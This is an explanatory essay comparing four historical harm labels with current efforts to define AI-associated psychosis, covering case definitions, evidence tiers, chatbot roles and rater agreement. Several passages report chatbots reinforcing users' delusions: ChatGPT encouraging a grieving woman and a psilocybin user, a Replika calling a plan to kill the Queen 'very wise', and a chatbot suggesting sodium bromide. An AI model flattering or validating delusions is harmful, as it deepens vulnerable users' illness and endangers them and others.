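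By 23 May CDC knew of 55 cases, 52 of them in women. Of the 40 patients who gave a menstrual history, 38 had fallen ill within five days of the start of a period, according to CDC's *Toxic-Shock Syndrome* (1980). The following week CDC's director testified at a Senate hearing on toxic waste dumps and had to answer questions about toxic shock, partly because the name led people to think the two were connected.

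Tampons were an obvious suspect, but most menstruating women used them, so high use among patients would prove little. Wisconsin's state epidemiologist, Jeffrey Davis, therefore compared patients with other women. In figures he released in June, 30 of 31 patients used tampons during every period, compared with 71 of 93 women from gynaecology clinics.

CDC then telephoned 52 patients and one friend of each. All the patients used tampons, and so did 44 of the friends. The 44 pairs in which both women used tampons provide no evidence about the risk. In the other eight pairs, only the patient used them. If tampons made no difference, the user in each of these pairs would have been equally likely to be the patient or her friend, and the chance of its being the patient all eight times would be 1 in 256. CDC announced the link on 27 June in its follow-up to *Toxic-Shock Syndrome* (1980), although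 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tampons, had wanted more studies first.

In September CDC interviewed another 50 patients, who had all fallen ill in July or August, and 150 other women. *Risk Factors for Development of Toxic Shock Syndrome* (Schlech, Shands and colleagues, 1982) reports that all 50 patients had used tampons, as had 125 of the other women. Among women who had used only one brand, 71% of the patients and 26% of the others had used Rely, a very absorbent tampon made by Procter & Gamble. The company withdrew Rely on 22 September, three days after CDC published the result, and estimated its loss at $75 million.

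Procter & Gamble objected that news stories mentioning Rely had biased the study. Publicity could also have exaggerated the link with tampons in general, because doctors who had read about the disease might diagnose it in menstruating women and miss it in everyone else. This is called ascertainment bias, which arises when doctors notice or record some cases more readily than others. The worry was reasonable, since Wisconsin officials later found that part of the peak in cases in August and September 1980 came from people who reported their own illness after seeing the news.

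But publicity can't explain the earliest cases. Between January and April 1980, before CDC's first report, 31 of the 36 cases in Minnesota and Wisconsin were in menstruating women, though officials there had expected to see mostly children. Researchers in Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa also stopped admitting patients to a joint study on the day the Rely result came out, so that the news would not affect who joined. They compared 80 patients with 160 neighbours and found that women who used tampons had about 18 times the odds of toxic shock during menstruation. *Tri-state toxic shock syndrome study* (1982) checked that result for several kinds of bias and upheld it. *Toxic shock syndrome*, by Shands, Schlech and colleagues, defended CDC's two studies in the same way. In 1986 and 1987, researchers searched for cases in six areas instead of waiting for reports, and found a stronger association.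 *Risk factors for menstrual toxic shock syndrome* (1989) gives an odds ratio of 29, based on 108 patients.

Old medical records provide a further check, because researchers can find cases in them that nobody diagnosed at the time. Petitti and Reingold (1991), in *Recent trends in the incidence of toxic shock syndrome in northern California*, report a rate among women in one health plan of 0.4 per 100,000 before manufacturers introduced "superabsorbent" materials in tampons and 2.2 per 100,000 afterwards. The rate among men stayed at about 0.1 from 1972 to 1987. The women's rate fell to 1.5 after manufacturers changed their tampons again, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

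The evidence against Rely was weaker than the evidence against tampons in general. In Minnesota, where officials searched equally hard for cases throughout, there were 55 tampon-associated cases in Rely's last nine months on sale and 59 in the nine months after its withdrawal. Women had switched brands. The number of patients who used only Rely fell from 25 to 1, while the number who used Tampax rose from 7 to 27. The three-state study suggested that absorbency mattered more than brand, although CDC's second study had found no difference in absorbency between the tampons used by patients and those used by other women.

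Manufacturers then made their tampons less absorbent, and reported menstrual cases across the country fell from 812 in 1980 to 45 in 1989. CDC's *Reduced Incidence of Menstrual Toxic-Shock Syndrome* argues that the drop was not just due to doctors losing interest in reporting, since reports of other toxic shock cases remained constant. But its own totals imply that those reports also fell, from 78 to 16, so some of the decline in menstrual cases was probably due to less reporting. The active search for cases is better evidence that the disease became rarer. It found 1.0 menstrual case per 100,000 women in 1986, compared with 6.2 to 12.3 in three states in 1980.

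### EVALI

In the summer of 2019, hospitals in Wisconsin and Illinois began to report severe lung injuries in young people who vaped. Within weeks, the CDC and the states defined a case as a patient who had vaped in the 90 days before falling ill, had abnormal lungs on a scan, and had no infection or other illness that would explain the damage.

The name came after the definition. In early September, *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use* (Schier, Meiman and colleagues, 2019) still described the illness in its title instead of naming it. By 18 October, when CDC published *Interim Guidance for Health Care Providers Evaluating and Caring for Patients* (Siegel, Jatlaoui and colleagues, 2019), the agency had settled on "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use associated lung injury", or EVALI, and already had detailed information on 867 patients.

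Because the definition required vaping, a count of cases could not show that vaping was responsible. But the definition did not specify what was vaped, and investigators looked for a substance in the products that might be responsible. Of the 867 patients, 86% said they had used products containing THC, the main intoxicating ingredient of cannabis. New York's health department had already warned on 5 September about vitamin E acetate, an oily additive its laboratory had found in patients' devices. *Investigation of Vaping Fluids Recovered From New York State* later reported it in 65% of the cannabis fluids from EVALI patients.

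In *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak*, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) tested fluid washed from the lungs of 29 patients. All 29 samples contained vitamin E acetate, and none contained measurable amounts of the other oils the researchers had suspected. That result would mean little if healthy people also had vitamin E acetate in their lungs, so the researchers asked for a comparison with healthy volunteers.

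The comparison followed in December. *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health* reports that 48 of 51 patients had vitamin E acetate in their lung fluid, compared with none of 99 people who had never smoked, who smoked only cigarettes or who vaped only nicotine. This shows that vitamin E acetate is not normally present in the lungs, but it can't separate the additive's effects from those of anything else in THC products. A stricter test would have examined people who had vaped the same illicit cannabis and stayed well.

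Other evidence helps fill the gap. In Minnesota, a laboratory found vitamin E acetate in products from 11 of 12 patients. According to *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients*, it was also in illicit products police seized in 2019, but not in the few seized in 2018, before the outbreak. Mice that inhaled it developed fat-filled cells in their lungs. The case that the additive caused the illness seems strong, and it rests on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

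It may not explain every case. By February 2020, CDC had received reports of 2,807 cases and 68 deaths, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Harmful Compounds in Electronic Cigarettes*. About one patient in seven said they had vaped only nicotine. Some of these patients were mistaken or lying, since Blount and colleagues found traces of THC in the lungs of three people who denied using it. Others may have had a different illness, because CDC's definition was broad enough to catch most true cases and so probably included some false ones, as *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak* explains. In Illinois, though, 9 of 121 patients showed no sign of THC use, and *Characteristics of Persons Who Report Using Only Nicotine-Containing Products* suggests that their injuries may have had another cause.

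The name still implies that e-cigarettes in general are to blame. *Analysis of state portrayals of the risks of e-cigarette use* (2022) found that, as of January 2020, three-quarters of 24 state health departments did not present THC products as the main cause on their websites. It argues that this could discourage smokers from switching to e-cigarettes. It also recommends that states say vitamin E acetate "and not e-cigarette use" caused EVALI, which goes slightly too far given the Illinois patients.

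### Excited delirium

In 1981 a Colombian smuggler died in Miami after a packet of cocaine burst inside him. A few hours before his death, he had become so agitated that six hospital attendants restrained him. The psychiatrist David Fishbain and the forensic pathologist Charles Wetli published the case as cocaine poisoning that took the form of "excited delirium". *'Excited Delirium', acute behavioural disturbance, death and diagnosis* traces the modern diagnosis to this case.

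The smuggler had swallowed an enormous dose. In 1985 Wetli and Fishbain used the same explanation for seven recreational users whose average cocaine level was too low to be fatal by itself. All seven had become paranoid and violent and were restrained. Four were hog-tied, with their hands and feet bound together behind them, and most of the seven died in police custody. Wetli and Fishbain nevertheless attributed the deaths to cocaine.

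Later writers changed the definition or added to it. *The role of restraint in fatal excited delirium* (2020) lists extreme agitation and delirium, often with aggression, tolerance to pain, unusual strength and a high temperature. No autopsy finding identifies the condition, so pathologists diagnose it by exclusion, after ruling out everything else.

A pathologist who uses such a diagnosis has to rule out the alternatives. One was that the restraint had killed these people, for instance by preventing them from breathing properly, which can also leave few traces in the body. But descriptions of excited delirium treated the restraint as a consequence of the patient's behaviour. A pathologist could then read "he was so violent that officers had to hold him down" as support for the diagnosis, when it should have prompted questions about how long they held him and whether anyone knelt on his back.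 Once the death certificate named a medical condition, police and prosecutors had less reason to ask those questions.

Miami had an early warning of this danger. In the late 1980s, Wetli used similar reasoning to attribute the deaths of a series of Black women to cocaine and sex. The county's chief medical examiner later reviewed the cases and concluded that the women had been murdered, and police came to suspect a serial killer.

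The 1985 paper had no comparison group of equally agitated people who were not restrained. Checking whether such people died as often might have revealed the problem sooner. Thirty-five years later, *The role of restraint in fatal excited delirium* pooled published cases and found no evidence that the condition was fatal without aggressive restraint.

Defenders of the diagnosis pointed to a longer history. *Excited Delirium and Sudden Death* (2016) compares it to "Bell's mania", a state of agitation with delusions and fever that killed about three-quarters of patients in nineteenth-century accounts. The comparison is fair evidence that severe agitation can be dangerous. But the article also quotes the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, who warned in 1867 against making such patients worse through "mischievous struggles with attendants". The precedent therefore also suggests that restraint was part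 of the danger.

The label was useful to several groups. *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* (2025) describes how Axon, which makes Tasers, promoted the diagnosis and emergency physicians cited it to justify sedating people with ketamine against their will. Bereaved families and civil rights groups argued that it concealed police violence. *Comprehensive Histological and Immunochemical Forensic Studies in Deaths Occurring in Custody* (2017) records both their objection and the conclusion of an American College of Emergency Physicians task force that the syndrome was real.

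The American Medical Association came out against the diagnosis in 2021, and the National Association of Medical Examiners stopped endorsing it in March 2023. That October, the American College of Emergency Physicians withdrew its approval of its own report. Doctors still see people who are dangerously agitated and confused, but these organizations reject the idea that the name explains why such people die.

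### "Crack babies"

The research behind this label began with a small clinical report in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1985. Ira Chasnoff and colleagues compared 23 women who had used cocaine during pregnancy with 15 who took methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, and 15 who used no drugs. The newborns whose mothers had used cocaine interacted less with people and responded poorly to their surroundings.

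Journalists, not the report, introduced the name "crack babies" as crack, a cheap, smokable form of cocaine, spread through American cities. Some predicted a generation of permanently damaged children, and in 1989 a columnist in *The Washington Post* wrote of a "bio-underclass". The label applied to any child whose mother had used crack during pregnancy, including a healthy one, and it never had a case definition that listed symptoms.

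Women who used cocaine while pregnant were more likely than other pregnant women to smoke, drink, live in poverty and go without prenatal care. Smoking reduces a baby's weight, and premature birth can affect development even if the mother took no drugs. A comparison that ignores these differences will attribute their effects to cocaine.

*Comparative Teratogenicity of Alcohol and Other Drugs* (1994) concluded that almost all the apparent effects of prenatal cocaine exposure on growth, physical features and the length of pregnancy disappeared after researchers accounted for prenatal care, lifestyle and other drugs. It drew no conclusion about long-term effects, for which there were few data. In 2001 Deborah Frank and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *JAMA* and found no convincing evidence that prenatal cocaine exposure harmed young children's development in ways distinct from the effects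 of tobacco, alcohol, marijuana or a poor environment.

Researchers can also choose a comparison group whose lives are similar from the start. *Infant Behaviors, Prenatal Cocaine Exposure, and Adult Intelligence* (2024) followed 196 children whose mothers had used cocaine and 188 whose mothers had not. Almost 98% of the mothers were on public assistance, so poverty is unlikely to explain much of any difference between the groups. The exposed babies' heads were on average 1.2 centimetres smaller at birth. The unexposed children had slightly more lead in their blood, and cocaine was one of several hazards in these neighbourhoods.

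None of this means cocaine is safe in pregnancy. *Prenatal Substance Exposure* (2023) describes a careful study in which exposed infants had poorer visual memory, and greater exposure was associated with more difficulty in planning and self-control in middle childhood. These effects matter to the children who have them, but they are far from what the press predicted. Researchers still have trouble isolating them. *Long-term effects following prenatal cocaine exposure* (Miazzi, Cestonaro and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles as the children's environment, other drugs, and the shortage of studies that follow people into adulthood.

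### What seems to separate them

| Label | Who named it, and on how many cases | First definition | First comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic shock syndrome | A paediatrician, on 7 (1978) | Physical signs, with no mention of tampons (1980) | Women without the illness in Wisconsin (1980) | Link to tampons confirmed; far fewer cases |
| EVALI | CDC, on at least 867 (2019) | Recent vaping and lung damage with no other explanation (2019) | 99 people who did not vape THC (2019) | Vitamin E acetate the likely cause of most cases |
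| Excited delirium | A psychiatrist and a pathologist, on 1 (1981), then 7 (1985) | Agitation and related signs, with no autopsy finding | None in the 1985 paper | Rejected by medical bodies, 2021–2023 |
| "Crack babies" | Journalists, after a report on 23 women (1985) | Any child whose mother used cocaine while pregnant | 30 women who did not use cocaine (1985) | Smaller effects, hard to separate from other hazards |

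The number of cases behind the name does not predict the outcome. Todd had seven patients, and so did Wetli and Fishbain in 1985.

A definition that leaves out the suspected cause looks more promising. The CDC defined toxic shock by its physical signs, so men and children could qualify, and the concentration of cases among menstruating women was a finding rather than a result of the definition. The definition also let officials sort complaints. By January 1981 the FDA had received 362 complaints about tampons, and 128 of them met the definition. Officials also reviewed 7,321 reports from manufacturers' complaint files, but none contained enough information to confirm a case.

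EVALI is a partial exception, since its definition required vaping. It still worked because vaping was a broad category, and investigators could search within it for a particular ingredient. "Crack babies" did not allow a similar search, because the exposure was the whole definition. The Vanderbilt definition of AI-associated psychosis has a related weakness, because a case counts only after a clinician blames the chatbot.

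How well a comparison group is chosen seems to matter more than how early it is included. Chasnoff's report had two comparison groups from the start, while Todd's had none. But Chasnoff's groups were small, and the women who used no drugs differed from the cocaine users in many ways besides cocaine. CDC's investigators compared patients with friends of the same age from the same area, who would have had similar lives and seen the same tampons on sale.

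Being able to measure an exposure is also not enough to find the cause. Laboratories could measure cocaine in the blood of the dead and in a newborn's first stool at least as precisely as a telephone interviewer could establish which brand of tampon someone used. In the excited delirium cases, restraint was the more likely cause, and witnesses could have described it too. Pathologists measured cocaine because the label had led them to look for it.

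Interested parties were involved in at least three of the four cases, but they did not all want the same outcome. Procter & Gamble stood to lose millions if the link to Rely was right, so it attacked CDC's studies and obtained the anonymised data to reanalyse them. It also went to court for the names of the women who had taken part, and lost. The tampon link survived these challenges. Axon and many police forces benefited from the excited delirium label, and the people best placed to challenge it were grieving families with few resources. Mothers who used crack were probably in an even weaker position to object. A label may therefore be more trustworthy when a well-funded opponent has tried to refute it and failed. AI companies have a reason similar to Procter & Gamble's to dispute "AI psychosis", and they also hold most of the chat logs that outsiders would need to test it.

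These comparisons are suggestive at best, because all four cases are famous and their outcomes were known before anyone looked for differences. With only four cases, it is also easy to find a feature that fits by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each feature was present in each case, any one feature would match all four outcomes one time in 16, and someone who tried a dozen features would have a better than even chance of finding at least one match.

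For the same reason, two successes out of four do not mean that half of new harm labels prove sound. To estimate that share, someone would have to list every harm label that appeared in a given decade, including those that disappeared within months, and find out what became of each.

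## Writing a working definition of a case

*Lesson 1* of an introductory CDC course explains that epidemiologists must define a case before they can count any. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AI-associated psychosis, so each group writes its own and must make decisions about symptoms, severity, chatbot use, timing, evidence and exclusions.

Ms A, the patient in the UCSF case report *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), is a good test of each decision. She was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models work, but had never used a chatbot. She began using ChatGPT after a "36-hour sleep deficit". During another sleepless night she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also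 told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

### Symptoms and severity

The narrowest definition counts only delusions. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, says in an article quoted by O'Toole that the case reports are almost entirely about delusions, and that there is no evidence of AI influencing the other features of psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues compared the reported cases with the symptoms in the diagnostic manuals and reached a similar conclusion. Hallucinations are rare, and most involve sensing a voice or an intention in the chatbot's text. People withdraw from their families but talk intensely to the chatbot, whereas many people with schizophrenia lose interest in company altogether.

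A rule based only on delusions would include Ms A but leave out her racing thoughts and rapid speech, which suggest mania. It seems better to record every symptom separately and require at least one psychotic symptom for a case.

Raters also need to know what counts as a delusion. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that the textbook definition does not cleanly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiracy theories. Some researchers use a very loose rule. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two raters looking for delusional content in messages from simulated chatbot users were given "intense emotional attachment to the AI" as an example. Attachment is not a belief, and applying the same rule to real people would count many who are in love but not delusional. A stricter rule would require that the person kept the belief after seeing good evidence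 against it.

For severity, researchers can borrow from the ICD's definition of gaming disorder and require that the symptoms seriously disrupt the person's life. They could also require a hospital admission, which is easy to verify but would leave out people whose families looked after them at home.

### Chatbot use and timing

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) defines AI psychosis as psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after "intense AND/OR prolonged interaction" with AI, but doesn't specify how many hours or weeks that means. A rule requiring months of use would exclude one of the best-documented cases, that of Ms A, who had apparently been using a chatbot for a day or two.

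Any threshold for chatbot use would be a guess at this stage. Torous told The Harvard Gazette that the risks include conversations of thousands of messages, believing the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps talking to it by voice. But if a definition required long conversations, nobody could use the resulting cases to find out whether length matters. It is safer to require only some chatbot use and record the details. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that doctors take a "technological history" by asking which systems the patient uses, for how long and at what time of night, whether the patient has named the chatbot or fallen in love with it, and what happens when they stop.

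Timing raises a similar problem. The CDC's definition of EVALI required vaping within the previous 90 days. But the Brighton Collaboration, an international network that writes case definitions for vaccine safety, advises against fixed windows. Its definition of *Stillbirth* does not specify how soon after a mother's vaccination the death must occur, because no evidence supports a particular interval and an arbitrary one could bias later research. The Collaboration recommends that investigators record the interval and look for clusters during analysis.

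A time window would work especially badly for chatbots. Ms A became psychotic again three months after her first episode, so a 30-day window starting from her first use would miss the relapse. A window starting from the most recent use would include it, but would also include any daily user who fell ill, whatever the cause.

### Evidence and exclusions

The number of cases can depend heavily on what evidence researchers accept. *Neonatal seizures* (Pellegrin, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) cites a British study of 51 very premature babies. Observation alone identified seizures in 4% of them, while a simplified recording of brain activity identified seizures in 22%. Some of the extra cases may have been false alarms, since such recordings can be wrong in premature babies.

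For AI-associated psychosis, the evidence may come from the person, a relative, a clinician or the chat log. People in the middle of an episode often don't recognise their beliefs as delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from users and people close to them, and found that second-hand reports mentioned loss of insight far more often than users' own reports did. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped sleeping but not know what the chatbot told him. A clinician can examine him but may not ask about chatbots.

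A chat log records what each side wrote, but little about the rest of the person's life. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 users. One had discussed the hallucinogen DMT and supposed discoveries in physics before trying to found a church. A reader of the messages alone would not learn whether this user had a family history of psychosis. Ms A's case is unusually informative because her doctors had her chat log and medical history and could examine her.

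Her prescribed stimulant, lack of sleep or history of depression could also explain her illness, so a definition that excluded everyone with such risk factors would exclude her. Excluding people who had lost sleep would be a particular mistake, because a chatbot could plausibly cause psychosis by keeping someone awake.

Cases involving drugs are harder to classify. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who had taken psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn’t fried. It’s finally unboxed." The drug is a likely cause of his psychosis, but the chatbot may have made it worse. Pierre and colleagues mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a toxic salt, at a chatbot's suggestion. The advice contributed to that patient's psychosis, but it did so through poisoning.

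A sensible rule might exclude cases involving poisoning or brain disease, which explain the symptoms by themselves, and flag cases involving recreational drugs, stimulants or sleep loss. Researchers could then analyse their data with and without the flagged cases.

### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Investigators often sort cases into tiers by how sure they are of the diagnosis. NextGenU's *Step 4*, from an online epidemiology course, describes the usual scheme. A suspected or possible case has some features of the illness, a probable case has the typical features, and a confirmed case generally also has a positive laboratory test.

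No laboratory test can confirm psychosis, so an interview has to take its place. The tiers might be:

- **Suspected:** the person or someone close to them describes a fixed false belief, hallucinations or disorganised thinking.
- **Probable:** a clinician who treated the person recorded psychotic symptoms.
- **Confirmed:** two clinicians independently reached that conclusion after a standard diagnostic interview.

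The 185 reports could supply only suspected cases, because nobody could verify the diagnoses. The Vanderbilt patients and Ms A would be probable cases. These tiers measure certainty, not severity, a distinction Pellegrin and colleagues also make. A relative's account of a suicide may describe only a suspected case, while a mild episode that two psychiatrists examined is a confirmed one.

Chatbot use should not move anyone up a tier. In the CDC's *2012 Case Definitions*, a patient with a compatible illness becomes a probable case of anthrax if linked to a documented source of it. That rule is reasonable because everyone agrees the bacterium causes the disease. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots cause psychosis, so heavy use doesn't make it any more certain that someone is psychotic.

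### Leaving the cause out

The Brighton Collaboration also requires investigators to establish the outcome independently of the exposure when they test whether one causes the other. The Vanderbilt definition, "psychosis-worsening chatbot use", combines outcome and exposure in one judgement.

The alternative is to define the illness first. Suppose raters who know nothing about anyone's chatbot use identify 200 people with new or worsening psychosis and 200 similar people without it. Other researchers then find that 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second were heavy chatbot users. The 80 are the cases of AI-associated psychosis. Heavy use among the 60 people without psychosis suggests that many of the 80 would probably have been heavy users even if they had stayed well, which researchers could not learn from the 80 cases alone.

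Blinding raters is difficult when a patient says that ChatGPT is testing her. Someone could replace "ChatGPT" with "a device" in the notes before the raters see them, although some raters would probably still guess.

### What each name implies

The choice of name can bring back assumptions that a careful definition has left out.

| Name | Symptoms covered | Claim about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis" | Psychosis, but in practice also romance, mania and heavy use | Implied |
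| "AI-induced psychosis" | Psychosis | AI brought it on |
| AI-associated psychosis | Psychosis | None |
| AI-associated delusions | Delusions | None |
| "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" | Anything from a slight change in thinking to severe illness | None |

"AI psychosis" suggests a distinct kind of psychosis. It is also vague about the technology, since a program that reads X-rays is AI too. "AI-induced psychosis" names AI as the cause. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, use it as a provisional label and say that they do not mean "induced" causally. But they also prefer the term for its "greater etiological precision", and a term can't be more precise about causes if it makes no causal claim. They acknowledge that it probably covers several situations. A chatbot may only supply the topic of an existing psychosis or of a severe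 mood disorder, it may help set off psychosis in a vulnerable person, or it may reinforce an odd idea in someone who isn't psychotic.

"AI-associated delusions" is more specific than "AI-associated psychosis" and fits most reported cases, but it leaves out hallucinations and mania. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it refers to a symptom rather than a diagnosis. According to valethrum's blog post in *We Build Around It*, Morrin and colleagues call a delusion AI-associated if its content, conviction or development is linked in time to sustained use of AI. Someone whose existing delusion only takes on a new topic could therefore qualify.

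The last name began as "LLM (large language model)-induced psychological destabilisation" in *The Psychogenic Machine*. By 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues had replaced "induced" with "associated". The name is useful for discussing milder effects that a focus on psychosis would miss. As a case definition, it would need a minimum level of severity, because almost any conversation can change how someone thinks.

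### The four roles of a chatbot

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous instead proposed four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. Torous explained the roles to *The Harvard Gazette*.

- **Catalyst:** the chatbot sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis who was unlikely to develop it. Ms A is a possible example, although her stimulant and lack of sleep make it hard to be sure.
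- **Amplifier:** the chatbot worsens an existing illness. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a chatbot romance keeps him awake all night and he stops seeing people.
- **Co-author:** the chatbot and the user develop a harmful story together. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. His Replika companion had told him that his plan was "very wise", as Nielsen and Osler recount.
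- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot. A person who is developing schizophrenia may come to believe that it has supernatural powers, and would probably still become ill if someone took it away.

Torous wants clinicians to ask whether the AI is the catalyst, rather than whether a patient has "AI psychosis". That is a better question, but the AI can have several of the four roles in one case, because they don't form a single scale. The first two depend on the patient's history, the third on what the chatbot wrote, and the fourth on what the patient believes. ChatGPT may have been a catalyst for Ms A, her conversations with it read like co-authorship, and she believed it was testing her.

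*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* gave each patient a single role, and the raters judged most to be amplifier cases. Answering four separate questions about each patient would preserve more information. Calling a chatbot a catalyst is also a causal conclusion, so roles should be assigned during the analysis rather than used to decide who counts as a case.

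### Five hard cases

We can try two definitions on the same five invented people. The loose one, from *The Psychogenic Machine*, counts any adverse psychological symptom that starts or worsens after intense or prolonged interaction with AI. The strict one, which is only an illustration, requires new or clearly worse psychotic symptoms, disruption of the person's life, prior chatbot use confirmed by a record or log, and no poisoning or brain disease.

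| Person | Loose | Strict | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widow calls a chatbot her partner, knows it is software, and has slept badly since an update changed its manner | Yes | No | She becomes certain that it is a living man who is being held captive |
| A retired engineer has spent months with a chatbot on a new theory of gravity and is cheerful and well | Unclear | No | He rejects every correction and sells his house to publish the theory |
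| A man with long-standing schizophrenia used to get messages from the radio and now gets them from ChatGPT | Unclear | No | His symptoms become more severe |
| A woman who has never used a chatbot believes that an AI controls her thoughts | No | No | Her phone contains months of conversations |
| A student has talked to a chatbot for four nights and has mania without delusions | Yes | No | He comes to believe that he has a divine mission |

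None of the five meets the strict definition. Two meet the loose one, or four if a rater treats an eccentric theory as a symptom and a change of topic as a worsening.

The widow resembles the man Vasiliu describes, who has five virtual lovers. Both have a problem that deserves attention, but neither has lost touch with reality. Nielsen and Osler argue that falling in love with a chatbot may be an appropriate response to a product built to encourage attachment, and they compare it to mourning a character in a film.

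Only the engineer's response to criticism would show whether the engineer has a delusion or a hobby, and a chat log may contain only praise. For the man with schizophrenia, the question is whether his illness has worsened or only the subject of his delusions has changed. People have included new machines in their delusions for at least two centuries. In 1810 a London apothecary described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

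The Vanderbilt study put people like the woman in a separate category for AI-related delusions without documented chatbot use. These patients are a useful comparison, because chatbot conversations are unlikely to explain their illness. But some may have used chatbots without anyone recording it. "Never used AI" also needs a definition. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that social media platforms were reading their thoughts. The loose definition puts "generative" in brackets, so a rater could count a video app's recommendations as AI.

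The student may be in more danger than any of the others. Broadening "psychosis" to include him would make the term less clear, so mania should probably have its own case definition.

### Checking that raters agree

A definition is not much use if two people apply it to the same report and reach different answers. Researchers test for this by having people rate the same reports separately. Morrin and colleagues had pairs of clinicians rate delusions in each of their 185 reports as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. The two ratings matched in 131 reports (70.8%), and a third rater settled the other 54.

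Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Two people who chose ratings at random, but used each one as often as the real raters did, would also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for delusions was 0.52. With raw agreement of 70.8%, that implies chance agreement of about 39%, because (0.708 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) is 0.52. Random ratings would have matched in about 72 reports. The raters agreed on 59 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 113, or roughly half.

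Correcting for chance agreement can make a big difference. Raters agreed 93.5% of the time both on whether someone had been sent to hospital against their will and on whether someone had harmed another person, but kappa was 0.78 for the first and only 0.27 for the second. Very few reports described harm to others, so two raters who almost always chose "not mentioned" would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance. The raters disagreed about such harm in about 12 reports, and the study finally counted it in only five.

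Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer dominates. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), psychiatrists judged whether case descriptions contained enough information for a diagnosis. Kappa was 0.593, but Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.874. Lopsided answers don't explain the poor result for delusions, because the final ratings there were fairly even, with delusions present in just over half of the reports.

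*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) analysed only measures with a kappa above 0.60. By that rule, Morrin's group could have kept grandiose beliefs (0.64) and belief in AI consciousness (0.64), but would have had to drop delusions, its main outcome, and first presentation of a new mental illness (0.35). The low kappa for first presentation is a bad sign for the catalyst role, which depends on knowing whether an illness is new.

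Morrin and colleagues note that the reports were brief and did not always describe how firmly people held their beliefs, so the raters may not have been at fault. A new survey could ask whether anyone had challenged the belief and what happened next. Doctors' notes seem easier to classify. The Vanderbilt raters agreed on 86.1% of patients when sorting them into three groups, and if they used each group about as often as the final results suggest, kappa would be roughly 0.79.

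When the rules are unclear, raters can discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rules and try again on new material. Moore and colleagues did this for three rounds and ended with a kappa of 0.613. High agreement doesn't make a definition right, because two raters could agree perfectly on who is in love with a chatbot and wrongly call all of those people psychotic.

### Should it be a separate diagnosis?

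A working definition that raters can apply consistently may be enough for research. Au Yeung and colleagues discuss whether AI-associated psychosis should also become a separate diagnosis, but they don't take a position.

Most of their arguments for a diagnosis are about its usefulness. It could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, lead to specific treatments, give researchers common criteria and let regulators track harm as they track the side effects of medicines. It could also put pressure on AI companies and help patients convince doctors and insurers that their problem is real. They also argue that the illness itself seems new. People have long had delusions about technology, but a chatbot can answer, agree and add details to the delusion.

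One argument against a new diagnosis is that chatbot use may be one more stress that can bring on a known illness, as losing a job can, and doctors could note it alongside an existing diagnosis. A new diagnosis might suggest that chatbots cause psychosis, which nobody has shown. It could also stigmatise users and draw attention away from other harms, such as a chatbot that endlessly reassures someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The label could also create looping effects, in which people come to understand their experiences through it.

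Most of the practical benefits don't require a new diagnosis. Doctors can ask about chatbots now, and a regulator can collect reports using a working definition. Insurance coverage is an exception, since insurers often pay only for listed conditions, but many of these patients already qualify for a listed diagnosis.

Nielsen and Osler have a more basic objection, based on the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Seeing, remembering, imagining and hallucinating a white mouse are different experiences with the same content. Similarly, a belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia or in Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI may therefore put unrelated illnesses together. The form of these delusions is no better basis for a new category,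 because grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions already occur in many disorders.

They also object to calling the condition a technological *folie à deux*, an old term for a delusion that one person passes to another. The original concept requires the person who passes on the delusion to be psychotic, and a chatbot is not.

The point about content seems right, and it counts against any diagnosis based on what patients believe, but less against one based on how the belief developed. ChatGPT helped Ms A elaborate on her theory, which a radio cannot do for a listener. Research is needed to determine whether that produces a different illness or only brings on a familiar one faster.

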